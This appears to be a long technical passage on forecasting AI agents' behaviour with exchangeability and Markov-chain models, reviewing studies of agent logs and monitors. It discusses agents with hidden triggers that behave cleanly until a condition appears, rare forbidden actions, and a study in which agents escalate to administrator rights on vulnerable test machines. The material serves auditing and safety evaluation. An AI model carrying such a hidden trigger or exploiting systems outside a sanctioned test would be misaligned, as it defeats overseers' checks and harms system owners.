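Suppose the first 100 goes are all blue. A forecaster who assumes exchangeability and starts from a uniform prior gives a probability of 101/102, or about 0.99, that the next go is blue. That forecast will probably do well for some time. The same forecaster gives a probability of only about one in 42,000 that blue's long-run frequency is below 90%. But if the game continues long enough, the actual chance is about 80% that, at any given late point, blue's share of all goes so far is below 90%.

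Further data don't correct the error, because the exchangeability assumption makes the forecaster certain that the frequency of blue will converge, and in this game it never does. *One Probability, Two Roles* (2026) points out that exchangeability links coherent forecasts to long-run frequencies, but that it usually doesn't hold when a process adapts. An agent that keeps notes between episodes might behave a little like the game, since one bad note could affect every later episode until something overwrites it.

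### Weaker symmetries, wider mixtures and checks

A weaker symmetry assumption can improve the forecast. Suppose 20 reds follow the 100 blues. The exchangeable forecaster gives another red a probability of 21/122, or 0.17. One who assumes only Markov exchangeability, and counts what followed each colour, gives it 20/21, or 0.95, which is much nearer the truth. But the second forecaster still expects the frequency of blue to converge, and the colours are not a Markov chain, because the chance of a change depends on the hidden score.

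*Exchangeable Random Sequences* (2012) notes that de Finetti's theorem is a special case of a more general result for stationary processes, but the red-or-blue example doesn't meet even the weaker assumption of stationarity. Weakening the assumption protects against more mistakes, but it also means that more must be learned from the same record.

Another reply is to mix hypotheses that have different symmetries, or none. Schwarz's *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?* considers 20 coin tosses that alternate between heads and tails. A forecaster who treats the tosses as exchangeable and starts with a uniform prior gives the next toss even odds, although most people would expect the pattern to continue. Schwarz thinks a rational observer should spread belief over fixed patterns, Markov chains and constant chances. Such a mixture has no useful symmetry as a whole, though parts of it do.

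Wide mixtures can learn quickly when their hypotheses assign very different probabilities to the observed data. Suppose "alternates forever, starting with heads" has a prior probability of one in a million, and the rest goes to the exchangeable forecaster's uniform prior. After 20 alternating tosses that start with heads, the probability of the alternating hypothesis rises to about 80%. But "never fails" and "clean until C" assign the same probability to every record without C, so in a mixture that contains both, such records don't change their relative odds from those in the prior.

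The observer can also check the symmetry assumption. Gelman and Hennig (2015), in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, object that strict exchangeability is an "implicit commitment to stick to it whatever will be observed", which seems too strong. If an agent succeeds in 100 episodes and then fails in 100, the rule of succession gives the next success a probability of 0.50, the same as if the successes and failures had been mixed together. Anyone who read the log would conclude that something had changed. If all orders of these results were equally probable, this one would have a chance of about one in 10⁵⁹. Such checks can reveal that a symmetry has already failed, but an observer who infers that it will hold next month because it has held so far is again relying on induction.

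### What knowledge of the system adds

Vovk (2025), in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, recalls Leibniz's objection to Jacob Bernoulli that causes do not remain constant, so probabilities don't either. AI systems are unusual in that their operators can hold some causes constant.

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. If the weights and sampling settings are fixed, the same context always gives the same probabilities for the next action. This supports a symmetry between repeated visits to an identical context, but long contexts recur too rarely for it to help much with forecasting. Even with fixed weights, a model that reads notes from its earlier episodes may act differently from one day to the next.

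An operator can keep one episode from influencing later ones by clearing the context and resetting the databases after each episode. If the weights are fixed and the environment is otherwise stable, every attempt at a given task then has the same distribution. This supports partial exchangeability, with each task as its own group, but it doesn't show that a new task will resemble the old ones.

If the tasks are also drawn at random from a fixed list, a task's place in the order gives no information about its difficulty. Together, the three conditions make complete episodes exchangeable across tasks. None of them makes the labelled steps Markov exchangeable, since that depends on whether labels such as "retrying" capture everything relevant to the next step. A harness that showed the model only the current label would help, but the environment's behaviour would also have to depend only on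 that label.

Random drawing is the strongest of these grounds because an observer can carry it out and document it, and it works even if the agent has a hidden trigger. If C is a feature of some tasks on the list, "clean until C" describes an agent whose failure rate equals the share of tasks with that feature. An agent that failed on 3% or more of draws would produce 99 clean episodes less than 5% of the time. This calculation requires neither a prior nor a guess about what C is. If someone hand-picked the 99 tasks, they may have left out every task with the feature.

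For episodes that have already finished, random selection justifies the inference by itself. Suppose an auditor picks 99 of last month's 10,000 episodes at random and finds them all clean. If 300 or more of the 10,000 were bad, the chance of a clean sample would again be below 5%. This holds even if the operator updated the model halfway through the month or the agent kept notes throughout, because random selection makes the reviewed episodes representative of the rest.

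Random draws can still miss rare triggers. If C affects 1% of the tasks, 99 draws will miss it about 37% of the time. Random draws also cannot detect a C that is not on the list, such as a future date or a tool the operator has not yet installed. For such a trigger, the observer must again compare the prior weights of "never fails" and "clean until C".

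## Computing a forecast many steps ahead

Once an observer has accepted a symmetry assumption, forecasting is a matter of calculation. Suppose the refund agent's labelled steps are Markov exchangeable across episodes joined end to end, so that the observer should predict with a mixture of Markov chains. The procedure is then:

1. Count how often the agent moved from each state to each other state.
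2. Add the prior weights to the counts. This gives a Dirichlet posterior for each row of the transition matrix.
3. Draw a complete matrix at random from these posteriors.
4. Calculate the forecast as if that matrix were the true one, either with a formula or by simulating many episodes.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for several thousand matrices and average the results.

Step 2 treats the rows of the transition matrix separately. Fortini and Petrone prove that this is correct exactly when the forecast for the next state depends only on the current state and on past moves out of it. An observer who thinks a bad payment provider causes both more retries and more failed retries needs a joint posterior for the whole matrix.

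### Fifty refund episodes

Suppose 50 episodes all start in "working" and all reach an end, with these transition counts:

| From / to | working | retrying | success | failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| working | 0 | 40 | 35 | 5 | 80 |
| retrying | 30 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 40 |

The observer defined the labels so that moves with a zero count are impossible. Dividing each count by its row's total gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.4375 and 0.0625 for the moves out of "working", and 0.75 and 0.25 for the moves out of "retrying". For now, we treat these proportions as exact.

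Let s be the probability that an agent now in "working" eventually succeeds. It can succeed at once, or it can retry, return to "working" and have the same chance s again. Therefore

$$s=0.4375+0.50\times 0.75\times s,\qquad s=\frac{0.4375}{0.625}=0.70$$

With more states there is one such equation for each state, and matrix algebra solves them all together. Let U be the part of the transition matrix that covers moves between non-final states. Let r be the column of probabilities of moving straight to success, and let e be a row with a 1 for the starting state and zeros elsewhere. To succeed at exactly step t + 1, the agent has to make t moves among the non-final states and then move to success, which has probability eU<sup>t</sup>r. Adding these probabilities up gives

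$$P(\text{success within } d \text{ steps})=e\,(I+U+\cdots+U^{d-1})\,r=e\,(I-U^{d})\,V\,r$$

$$P(\text{eventual success})=e\,V\,r,\qquad V=(I-U)^{-1}$$

where I is the identity matrix. Each entry of V is the expected number of visits to one state before the episode ends, given the state where it starts. The formulas come from John Kemeny and Laurie Snell's work on absorbing chains, and *Measuring the Unmeasurable* applies them to AI agents. For the refund agent,

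$$U=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.50\\0.75&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad V=\begin{pmatrix}1.6&0.8\\1.2&1.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad r=\begin{pmatrix}0.4375\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

An episode that starts in "working" therefore includes 1.6 visits to "working" and 0.8 to "retrying" on average. The same few numbers give a range of forecasts:

| Forecast | Probability |
|---|---|
| Success within 1 step | 0.44 |
| Success within 3 steps | 0.60 |
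| Success within 5 steps | 0.66 |
| Eventual success | 0.70 |
| Eventual success, if the agent is now retrying | 0.53 |
| Two or more retries | 0.19 |

The last figure, 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50, is the probability of moving from "working" to "retrying", back to "working" and then to "retrying" again.

### What the chain adds to the success count

The forecast of 0.70 for eventual success equals the raw success rate, 35 out of 50. This is because an episode in the chain averages 80/50 visits to "working", each with a 35/80 chance of being immediately followed by success, and the 80s cancel. The same happens with any number of states, as long as every episode has ended and the observer uses the raw proportions.

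The other forecasts in the table cannot be computed from the success count alone. They show, for example, that raising the step limit from three to five adds about six percentage points to the success rate. With nine steps, the rate is within one point of its eventual 70%, so raising the limit further would add very little.

An observer with the full trajectories could count some of these figures directly. If far fewer than 66% of the 50 episodes succeeded within five steps, the observer would have reason to doubt the chain. The chain is more useful for events that are rare in the record or missing from it. For example, it gives a probability of about 1% for five or more retries, and 50 episodes may well include no such case.

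The chain can also forecast the effect of an untried change. Suppose a fallback payment tool would raise the probability of moving from "retrying" back to "working" from 0.75 to 0.90 and lower the probability of failing from "retrying" by the same amount. The probability of eventual success would then be 0.4375 / (1 − 0.50 × 0.90), or about 0.80.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives an approximation for small changes of this kind. It multiplies the expected number of visits to the changed state, the change in probability and the chance of success afterwards. Here that gives 0.8 × 0.15 × 0.70 = 0.084, whereas the exact increase is 0.095. The approximation is a little low because an agent that returns to work more often also gets more chances to use the new tool. The paper's worst-case bound allows a change of up to 0.89 in this example, which is too loose to be useful to the shop.

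The forecast of 0.80 assumes that everything else stays the same, and in particular that the cases the new tool rescues are as likely to succeed as any other case in "working". If the agent used to give up mainly on orders with corrupted records, most of the rescued cases might fail a step later. The observer would need episodes with the new tool to check this.

### Averaging over uncertain matrices

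The procedure draws many matrices because the observed proportions are not exact. With a prior weight of 1 on each of the five possible moves, the posterior for "working" is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 41, 36 and 6, and the posterior for "retrying" is Beta(31, 11). The average probability of eventual success is then about 0.68, and 95% of the drawn matrices give a value between roughly 0.55 and 0.80. Using only the 35 successes in 50 episodes would give an interval of about the same width, so modelling the steps doesn't make the success rate itself any more certain.

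Averaging over the posterior matters more for longer forecasts. The posterior average probability of ten or more retries in one episode is 1.2 in 10,000, while putting the average matrix into the formula gives 0.6 in 10,000. The two differ because uncertainty about a probability makes long runs more likely, as with pass^k.

To capture this effect, the observer must keep the same matrix throughout each simulated future. Drawing a new matrix at each step would give 0.6 in 10,000 again. If the forecast covers the next five episodes, as with pass^5 for separate customers, all five should share one matrix.

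### How errors grow with the horizon

The drawn matrices account for uncertainty about the transition probabilities, but the true process may differ from every one of them. A small error at each step can then become a large error over a whole path. Let the error of a forecast distribution be the largest difference between its probability for any event and the true probability. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), on deleting an agent's earlier reasoning to save space, proves a bound that applies here. If the error in the next step is at most ε after every possible history, then the error in the distribution over K-step paths is at most

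$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^K\ \le\ K\varepsilon$$

For 25 steps with an error of 0.02 each, the sum on the right limits the overall error to 0.5, while the expression on the left limits it to about 0.40. The lower limit comes from simulating the real agent and the forecast side by side, matching their random choices as far as possible. They agree at each step with probability at least 0.98, so they agree on all 25 steps with probability at least 0.98²⁵, or 0.60.

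A small error at each step can become a large error over many steps. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of taking a forbidden action at every step, and the forecast puts that chance at zero. The forecast is off by only 2 percentage points at each step, but over 25 steps the agent has about a 40% chance of taking the action at least once, and the forecast still puts that chance at zero.

Errors grow much more slowly if the forecast gives every possible move some probability. Fujikawa and colleagues compare two agents using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities for a trajectory. When the two agents' action probabilities stay within a small ratio of each other, this divergence grows at most in proportion to the mean number of steps. The largest error for any event is at most the square root of half the divergence, so it grows no faster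 than the square root of the mean number of steps. If every step's probabilities are right to within a factor of about 1.02, the limit on this error for 25 steps is about 0.05 instead of 0.40. This is a good reason to give some prior weight to every move the agent could make, even those it has never made.

The maximum error in the forecast depends on the number of steps the agent takes, not the number its budget allows. The refund agent takes 2.4 steps on average, so an error of 0.02 per step can change the probability of any event in an episode by at most 0.02 × 2.4, or about 0.05.

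A related result in reinforcement learning, the simulation lemma, puts an upper bound on the error in a predicted reward when the model of the environment is slightly wrong. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) replaces the usual bound with one that grows less than proportionally with the model's error, and shows that the new bound is the tightest possible. Adding up the errors of the steps can therefore overestimate the total error over a long horizon.

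Even an error of 0.02 per step is hard to achieve. An observer needs about 625 visits to a state to estimate a probability near one half with a standard error of 0.02, and the 50 refund episodes contain only 80 visits to "working" and 40 to "retrying".

### When two forecasters come to agree

More episodes reduce these errors, but how far into the future the improvement reaches depends on the prior. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the basic theorem, which is about two forecasters who see the same record but start with different beliefs, such as the shop's manager and an outside analyst. The theorem requires absolute continuity, which means that the manager gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability for the analyst, including events about the infinite future. If this condition holds, the analyst assigns probability one to their largest disagreement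 about any future event shrinking to zero as the record grows.

*The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) proves the theorem with a series of bets. Suppose the manager is certain that each episode succeeds independently with probability 0.5, and the analyst is certain that the probability is 0.6. They agree that the manager pays the analyst $9 after each success and the analyst pays the manager $11 after each failure. The manager expects to gain 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 9 = $1 per episode, and the analyst expects to gain 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 11 = $1. By the law of large numbers, each is certain of coming out ahead in the long run and considers it impossible that the other will.

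Miller and Sanchirico show how to construct such bets from any disagreement that keeps recurring. Therefore, if the two forecasters agree on what is possible, their forecasts must converge.

They think absolute continuity is a much stronger condition than it looks. A forecaster can give positive probability to every outcome when there are finitely many, but not to every infinite sequence, because there are uncountably many. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) sets out a converse that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1994. Suppose the manager gives positive probability to every finite record that the analyst considers possible. Then the manager's and analyst's forecasts of the whole future can converge, with probability one under the analyst's beliefs, only if absolute continuity holds.

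### A coin of unknown bias

An ordinary forecaster of successes and failures does not meet this condition. Suppose an agent's episodes succeed independently with probability 0.70, and the observer starts with a uniform prior on the success rate. As the observer sees more episodes, its forecast that the next one succeeds converges to 0.70, and its forecast that the next ten all succeed converges to 0.70¹⁰.

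Someone who knows that the agent's true success rate is 0.70 gives probability 1 to the event that its long-run success rate is exactly 0.70. The observer gives this event probability 0, both at the start and after any number of episodes, because a Beta distribution gives no probability to any single value. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* shows that the largest disagreement between the two about the whole future therefore stays at 1.

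For finite horizons, the length of the forecast matters relative to the length of the record. If the observer has seen n episodes and forecasts the share of successes in the next k, the variance is larger by a factor of about 1 + k/n than for someone who knows the rate. After 1,000 episodes with 700 successes, the 95% margins around 0.70 are roughly:

| Episodes ahead | Rate known to be 0.70 | Rate learned from 1,000 episodes |
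|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.090 | ±0.094 |
| 1,000 | ±0.028 | ±0.040 |
| 100,000 | ±0.003 | ±0.029 |

Forecasts much shorter than the record are therefore almost as good as if the observer knew the rate. For forecasts longer than the record, most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the rate.

Two observers who both have continuous priors can come to agree with each other about the whole future, even though neither comes to agree with someone who knows the truth, but this can take a long time. QuantEcon simulates a sceptic with a Beta(1, 8) prior and an optimist with a Beta(8, 1) prior, who watch a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by only about 0.01, but their probabilities for some events about the infinite future still differ by 0.23. In another simulation, QuantEcon drew the coin's bias from the sceptic's prior 80 times.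 Agreement came most slowly for coins that landed heads less than 0.4% of the time, because the optimist had given such low rates almost no prior weight. For the same reason, observers with very different priors may keep disagreeing about rare harmful acts for a long time.

The same difference arises when an agent never commits a certain harmful act. An observer with a uniform prior learns to forecast the next episode correctly, but always assigns zero probability to the agent never committing the act.

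If an observer starts with even odds that the rate is exactly zero, and otherwise uses the uniform prior, the observer gives "never" a probability of 0.99 after 100 clean episodes. This prior gives positive weight to the true rate, so it meets Blackwell and Dubins's condition and the observer's forecasts of the whole future converge to the truth. The same is true of the observer who knew that the success rate was either 0.9 or 0.5.

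### Agreement about the near future

For most practical purposes, agreement about the near future is enough. In *Weak and strong merging of opinions*, Kalai and Lehrer introduced a weaker notion of merging that concerns only the next observation, but it extends to any fixed number of observations because the errors of a few steps add up to a limited total. The observer with the uniform prior satisfies this notion for every true success rate strictly between 0 and 1. *Compatible Measures and Merging* weakens it slightly further by allowing exceptions at a share of times that shrinks to zero. This version holds whenever the observer's beliefs are suitably spread around the true process, even without absolute continuity.

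For a mixture of recurrent Markov chains, Fortini and Petrone prove that the forecast of what follows a state converges to the same limit as the observed proportions of what has followed it. So an observer of the refund agent can learn to forecast its next episode well, as long as the agent keeps visiting the relevant states.

Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1999), in *Bayesian Representation of Stochastic Processes under Learning*, used this kind of learning to revise de Finetti's theorem. They started from the fact that the same beliefs can be written as a mixture in infinitely many ways. For example, a coin whose bias comes from a uniform distribution can be described as a mixture of coins with known biases, as de Finetti did. One can also treat the whole process as a single component, or treat every infinite sequence of heads and tails as a separate component.

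Their working paper, *Patterns, Types, and Bayesian Learning* (1997), sets two requirements for a natural choice of components:

- The components are learnable. After a long record, the observer's near-term forecasts are almost the same as if someone had revealed the true component. Single infinite sequences fail this test, because no record of past tosses reveals the next one.
- Each component follows a pattern. Someone who knows the component would not change their forecasts of distant events after seeing the early record. The single-component description fails this test, because a long run of heads raises the forecast for every later toss.

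Only the coins with known biases pass both tests. The learnability requirement also excludes the useless mixture described earlier, in which each complete path of an agent was its own deterministic chain.

Jackson and colleagues replace exchangeability with a weaker condition, asymptotic mixing. Roughly, it requires that once the observer has seen enough, further observations hardly change forecasts of far-off events. Under this condition, a mixture that meets both requirements always exists, and any two such mixtures are equivalent for long-run forecasts. The condition covers all mixtures of Markov chains, so it applies to the refund agent if the Diaconis–Freedman theorem does.

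It excludes processes in which there is always something new to learn. In one example, new coins with unrelated unknown biases keep arriving, and a fixed share of the tosses always comes from coins that the observer knows nothing about. An agent whose operator kept adding unfamiliar tools might be similar. Even next-step forecasts would then repeatedly be less accurate than those of someone who knew how the agent handled each tool.

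Hidden conditions are a less severe problem. In *Learning the ergodic decomposition*, Al-Najjar and Shmaya (2014) study stationary processes, which include many hidden Markov models. They prove that an observer's near-term forecasts become almost as good as if the observer knew the long-run frequency of every finite pattern, except at a share of times that shrinks to zero. They also show that this exception is necessary, because for some stationary processes the forecasts keep going wrong at rare moments however long the record is.

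## Whether AI agents' recorded steps fit a Markov chain

An agent's log contains only tool calls, tool outputs and text, with no state labels. The theorems and formulas for Markov chains assume these labels are given, so the observer has to construct them.

### From logs to states

The most direct way to define the states is to write rules. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025), a system that monitors agents for danger, describes a simulated household agent's situation with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for longer than the limit. Each combination of answers is a state, so n questions give at most 2<sup>n</sup> states. The question about elapsed time keeps some history that the chain would otherwise lose. The household rules took about 200 lines of code, and each new domain needs its own rules.

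Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026), in *TriCEGAR*, learn the questions from the logs instead. Their program records variables such as the number of files written or whether the tests have passed, and builds a decision tree from them. At each branch it picks the question that most reduces the entropy, or uncertainty, of the agent's next action:

$$\text{gain}=H(A\mid B)-\sum_{b}\frac{|B_b|}{|B|}\,H(A\mid B_b)$$

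Here B is the set of recorded situations at that branch, B<sub>b</sub> is the subset with answer b, and A is the next action. Each final branch of the tree becomes a state. This method can merge situations that have the same next action but different likely outcomes. For example, the refund agent may call the payment system next whether or not it has mistyped the order number, so separating the two cases would not help predict the next action. Koohestani and colleagues planned a later stage to split such states but had not yet built it.

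Clustering groups steps by how similar they look. TraceToChain, the program behind *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, turns each step into a list of numbers that records, for example, the type of tool, whether the step is a retry and any error code. It then repeatedly merges the groups of steps that lie closest together. It chooses how many groups to keep using a score that compares each step's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. But steps that look alike can lead to different next steps. If an agent always retries exactly once, its first and second calls look identical unless the observer recorded which was the retry.

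In *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads all the runs, proposes categories for actions and results, merges categories that mean the same thing, and labels every step. Such labels can be unreliable. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, a language model's labels agreed only weakly with a person's. Labelling errors also make an agent appear to have memory. If the model sometimes labels a retry as new work, the earlier labels help to show which it was, so they improve the forecast even when the agent has no memory.

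ATLAS adds a second stage that can recover some of the history missing from the labels. An algorithm called Alergia arranges the labelled runs in a tree, where runs that begin with the same labels share a branch. It then merges points with similar observed continuations, so two steps with the same label stay separate if different steps tend to follow them. Given enough records of the agent that always retries exactly once, the algorithm should find two states labelled "call", one always followed by another call and the other always followed by "submit".

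### What coarse labels hide and fine labels cost

The 50 refund episodes used earlier contain 40 retries, of which 30 led back to "working". Suppose that the first retry in an episode led back to work in 22 of 25 cases, but later retries did so in only 8 of 15. The observer can use one label for all retries or separate labels for first and later ones:

| Forecast | One label | Separate labels |
|---|---|---|
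| Eventual success, from the start | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Eventual success, if the agent is now in its second retry | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Five or more retries in an episode | 0.010 | 0.004 |

The single label gives the right overall success rate because its errors for first and later retries cancel out. Checking only that rate would miss a large error in the forecast for an agent that has already retried.

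Separate labels make the estimates less precise. The estimate for later retries uses 15 cases and has a standard error of about 0.13, compared with 0.07 for the single label. Splitting the retries again by type of error would leave only a few cases in each group.

Studies often have very few cases per state. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues recorded 20 runs of at most 20 turns for each of 12 target computers, which gives at most 400 steps per computer. Two of the resulting models have 41 and 57 states. In the larger model, each state therefore had at most about seven visits on average. With seven visits, the estimate of a probability near one half has a standard error of 0.19.

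Wang and Wei used 30 episodes per task. They calculate that they would need between 530 and about 100,000 episodes to be 95% confident that every forecast they might make about a household task has an error of at most 0.1. This guarantee covers only sampling error. It assumes that the states form a Markov chain, an assumption they name as a main threat to the validity of their results.

The harness can also make the next step depend on more than the current one. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models with a harness that stops an episode if the agent makes the same call with the same arguments three times within six steps, or if it reaches a step limit. The chance that the episode ends on the next step therefore depends on the last few calls and the step number, which a label for the current call doesn't include.

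An observer who knows such a rule can add a counter to the state. Wang and Wei do this for a traffic law that gives a car ten seconds to move after the light turns green. Their state includes a countdown of 100 steps, which makes the rule Markov but greatly increases the number of states.

### Three tests of memory

The usual test compares a first-order chain, whose next state depends on the current one, with a second-order chain, whose next state depends on the last two. The second-order chain always fits the record at least as well, because it has more free parameters. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) therefore charges for them:

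$$\text{AIC}=2k-2\ell$$

Here k is the number of free parameters and ℓ is the logarithm of the highest probability the chain can assign to the record. The chain with the lower AIC is preferred, so the second-order chain must raise ℓ by more than the number of parameters it adds.

A Bayesian comparison of two chains averages over possible transition probabilities instead of using the best-fitting ones. The observer sets a prior over each chain's transition matrices and calculates the average probability of the record under that prior. The ratio of the two averages is the Bayes factor. It needs no separate penalty for extra parameters, because a chain with more parameters spreads its prior over more possibilities, but it depends on the choice of prior.

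Five episodes of the agent that always retries exactly once, joined end to end, contain ten moves out of "call", five to another call and five to "submit". The best first-order chain gives these moves a probability of (1/2)<sup>10</sup>, while the best second-order chain gives them probability 1. The second-order chain therefore raises ℓ by 10 ln 2, or about 6.9. After the penalty for its two extra parameters, AIC favours it by 9.9. With uniform priors, the first-order chain gives the same moves an average probability of 5! × 5!/11!, or 1/2772, and the second-order chain gives them 1/6 × 1/6, or 1/36, so the Bayes factor is 77 in favour of the second-order chain.

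The third test relies on Markov exchangeability, under which all sequences with the same first state and transition counts are equally probable. The observer chooses a statistic that measures some pattern in the steps and calculates it for the recorded sequence and every such reordering of it. The share of these sequences with a value at least as extreme as the recorded one's is an exact p-value, and calculating it doesn't require estimating the transition probabilities.

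For the retrying agent, a suitable measure is how evenly the calls are spread across episodes. After m episodes, any reordering with the same counts must divide 2m calls among m episodes with at least one call in each. The number of ways to do this is

$$\binom{2m-1}{m-1}$$

For five episodes there are 126 possible records, and only the real one has exactly two calls in every episode, so the p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008.

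| Episodes | AIC advantage of second order | Bayes factor for second order | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 8.8 | 1/10 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 77 | 1/126 |
| 10 | 23.7 | about 32,000 | 1/92,378 |

After only two episodes, AIC is lower for the model with the longer memory, even though a third of the equally probable orders are just as regular as the real one. Choosing a model by AIC therefore doesn't limit false alarms the way a p-value threshold does.

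With many labels and a short record, AIC has the opposite weakness. If there are ten labels, a second-order chain has 810 more free parameters than a first-order one, so AIC will choose it only if it raises ℓ by more than 810. A record of 120 steps can't raise ℓ by more than 120 × ln 10, or about 276, so AIC will choose the first-order chain no matter how strongly the agent's next step depends on earlier ones. Counting only the combinations that occur reduces the penalty, but most of those combinations will still have very few cases.

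Long records have too many reorderings to list, but a program can sample them by repeatedly swapping two stretches with the same first state and the same last state. Each swap leaves all the transition counts unchanged. The observer should choose the measure before looking at the record, since almost any sequence looks unusual by some measure.

Rejecting the Markov hypothesis shows that the labels are insufficient, but not why. The agent may remember its failures, or some episodes may be harder than others. An observer can avoid confusing refunds with disputed charges by swapping stretches of steps only between episodes of the same kind.

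### TraceToChain's tests on simulated agents

*Measuring the Unmeasurable*, published in April 2026, combines these steps in one procedure, TraceToChain. It clusters the agent's steps, counts the transitions, adds one to each count and fits a chain. It then uses AIC to compare first-order with second-order memory, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the number of steps in successful episodes with the chain's forecast. The test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. TraceToChain accepts the chain only if it passes both checks. If the chain fails either, the paper recommends dividing the record, choosing new features or using a richer model.

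The paper first tested these checks on simulated traces from processes of known order. The combined procedure accepted all 30 sets from first-order chains. For 15 sets from a second-order process, the check on success times rejected none, while AIC rejected all of them.

A check based on success times can miss memory because it doesn't use the states the agent passed through. If an agent is equally likely to finish from every state, its finishing times contain no information about the order of those states. The check would catch the agent that always retries exactly once, because the fitted chain predicts that half of all episodes have only one call. AIC correctly favoured the second-order chain in every set, but the margin was at least 1,310, so the memory was very strong. AIC could miss weaker memory in a shorter record.

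The main experiment used seven sets of 400 simulated traces, each named after a known agent design or benchmark. TraceToChain fitted a chain to 200 traces from each set and forecast the other 200. The success curve gives the probability that an episode has succeeded within a given number of steps:

| Simulated framework | Largest error in the success curve | p-value for success times |
|---|---|---|
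| ReAct | 0.048 | 1.000 |
| Reflexion | 0.052 | 0.992 |
| CoT agent | 0.018 | 1.000 |
| Toolformer | 0.052 | 1.000 |
| BabyAGI | 0.053 | 0.776 |
| AutoGPT | 0.039 | 0.987 |
| AgentBench | 0.021 | 0.988 |

An error of 0.053 is small. With 200 test traces, an observed success rate near one half has a standard error of 0.035, so even the true chain could easily differ from the observed curve by this much at the point where they are furthest apart. The p-values are less informative. For a correct chain they should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, but all seven are above 0.77, probably because the test assumes continuous times and rejects too rarely when many episodes finish on the same step.

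The traces all came from absorbing Markov chains. The researchers added noise to the features and cut about 5% of the traces short, but no language model chose any of the actions. The experiment shows that TraceToChain can recover a Markov chain when the traces come from one. The paper states that it "does not prove that operational agent traces are Markov", and suggests trying the same split next on the coding benchmark SWE-bench and on τ-bench.

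### Chains fitted to real agents

In ATLAS, a real agent based on the model DeepSeek V4 Flash ran 20 times on each deliberately vulnerable Linux machine, trying to gain administrator rights. In one learned chain, after finding an exploitable permission setting, the agent took control on its next step 30% of the time and otherwise kept exploring.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested whether the chains were useful by giving their contents to smaller models. Without help, the model ministral-14b took control in 1 of 60 attempts. It succeeded in 13 of 60 with a written guide based on the chains, and in 23 of 60 when a program tracked its position in the chain and suggested one action at a time. The chains therefore contained some information about what works on these machines. But advice can be useful without accurate probabilities, and the researchers did not compare the chains' forecasts with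 new runs of the original agent.

TriCEGAR provides even less evidence about real agents. Its 1,000 baseline traces are randomised sequences of file operations, so they cannot show whether a working agent's choices depend on its earlier steps.

The largest set of real action chains comes from *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026). The researchers placed 50 agents in a simulated social world with a public feed, private messages and group workspaces, and ran the same world ten times. The agents had no set task, and each kept its own notes. The researchers labelled every tool call by platform and action, such as posting or reading, and estimated the transition probabilities for all ten worlds together and for each separately. Most of these probabilities were similar across worlds.

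Stable transition proportions help forecast averages, but they aren't evidence that the actions form a Markov chain. The agent that always retries exactly once would also give the same proportions every time. Alisch and colleagues did not test whether knowing the actions before the latest one improves the forecast.

Their study contains two signs of memory. The researchers tracked each pair of agents from hour to hour, and the longer a pair had been in contact, the more likely it was to stay in contact, with the chance levelling off near 0.9 after seven hours. Their four-state chain puts the first six hours into a single state, from which a pair has a 4.2% chance each hour of reaching its seventh, even though a pair in its first hour cannot reach its seventh in the next hour. The rising chance of contact might reflect memory within each pair, or it might only mean that some pairs were better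 matched from the start.

An experiment with swapped histories separates these explanations for individual agents. When researchers restarted one agent with its own notes and conversation history, it took 49 actions in 24 hours. When they restarted it with the history of an agent that had fallen silent, it took none, although its model and assigned personality were the same. In another swap, an agent that sent 53 directed messages with its own history sent 1,148 with another agent's. These are only a few cases, and other agents' responses caused some of the difference. Still, they show that an agent's accumulated history can affect its behaviour far more than a label for its latest action could capture.

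None of these studies fitted a chain to some episodes of a real agent and then tested its many-step forecasts on other episodes. An observer could run such a test fairly simply by setting aside a fifth of the episodes, fitting several chains with different labels and memory lengths to the rest, and comparing the average log probability that each chain assigns to the steps in the held-out episodes. A chain with too little memory would score lower if the missing history mattered, and a chain with too many states would score lower because its probabilities would be poorly estimated.

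### Failure rates and errors that follow errors

Comparing success rates on short and long tasks is an indirect test of whether an agent's steps fit a Markov chain. In the simplest model of failure, every step has the same probability ε of ruining the task, so the agent completes T steps with probability (1 − ε)<sup>T</sup>. *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (Ord, 2025) uses a version of this model that replaces the number of steps with the time a human would need. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks should then succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord found that this model fitted data on AI agents from the evaluation group METR fairly well.

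A Markov process can have a failure rate that changes from step to step. The refund agent's chain is exactly Markov, but every episode still running is in "working" at one step and in "retrying" at the next, so its chance of failing alternates between about 6% and 25%.

Khanal and colleagues argue that failure accelerates on longer tasks. They ran 396 tasks in four length categories, for a total of 23,392 episodes. Average success with their standard harness was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium, 50.5% on long and 52.1% on very long ones. They treat a long task as four times the length of a short one, so they estimate a model's success rate on long tasks by raising its short-task rate to the fourth power. This gives 33.0% for Qwen3 30B, which actually succeeded on 22.2% of long tasks.

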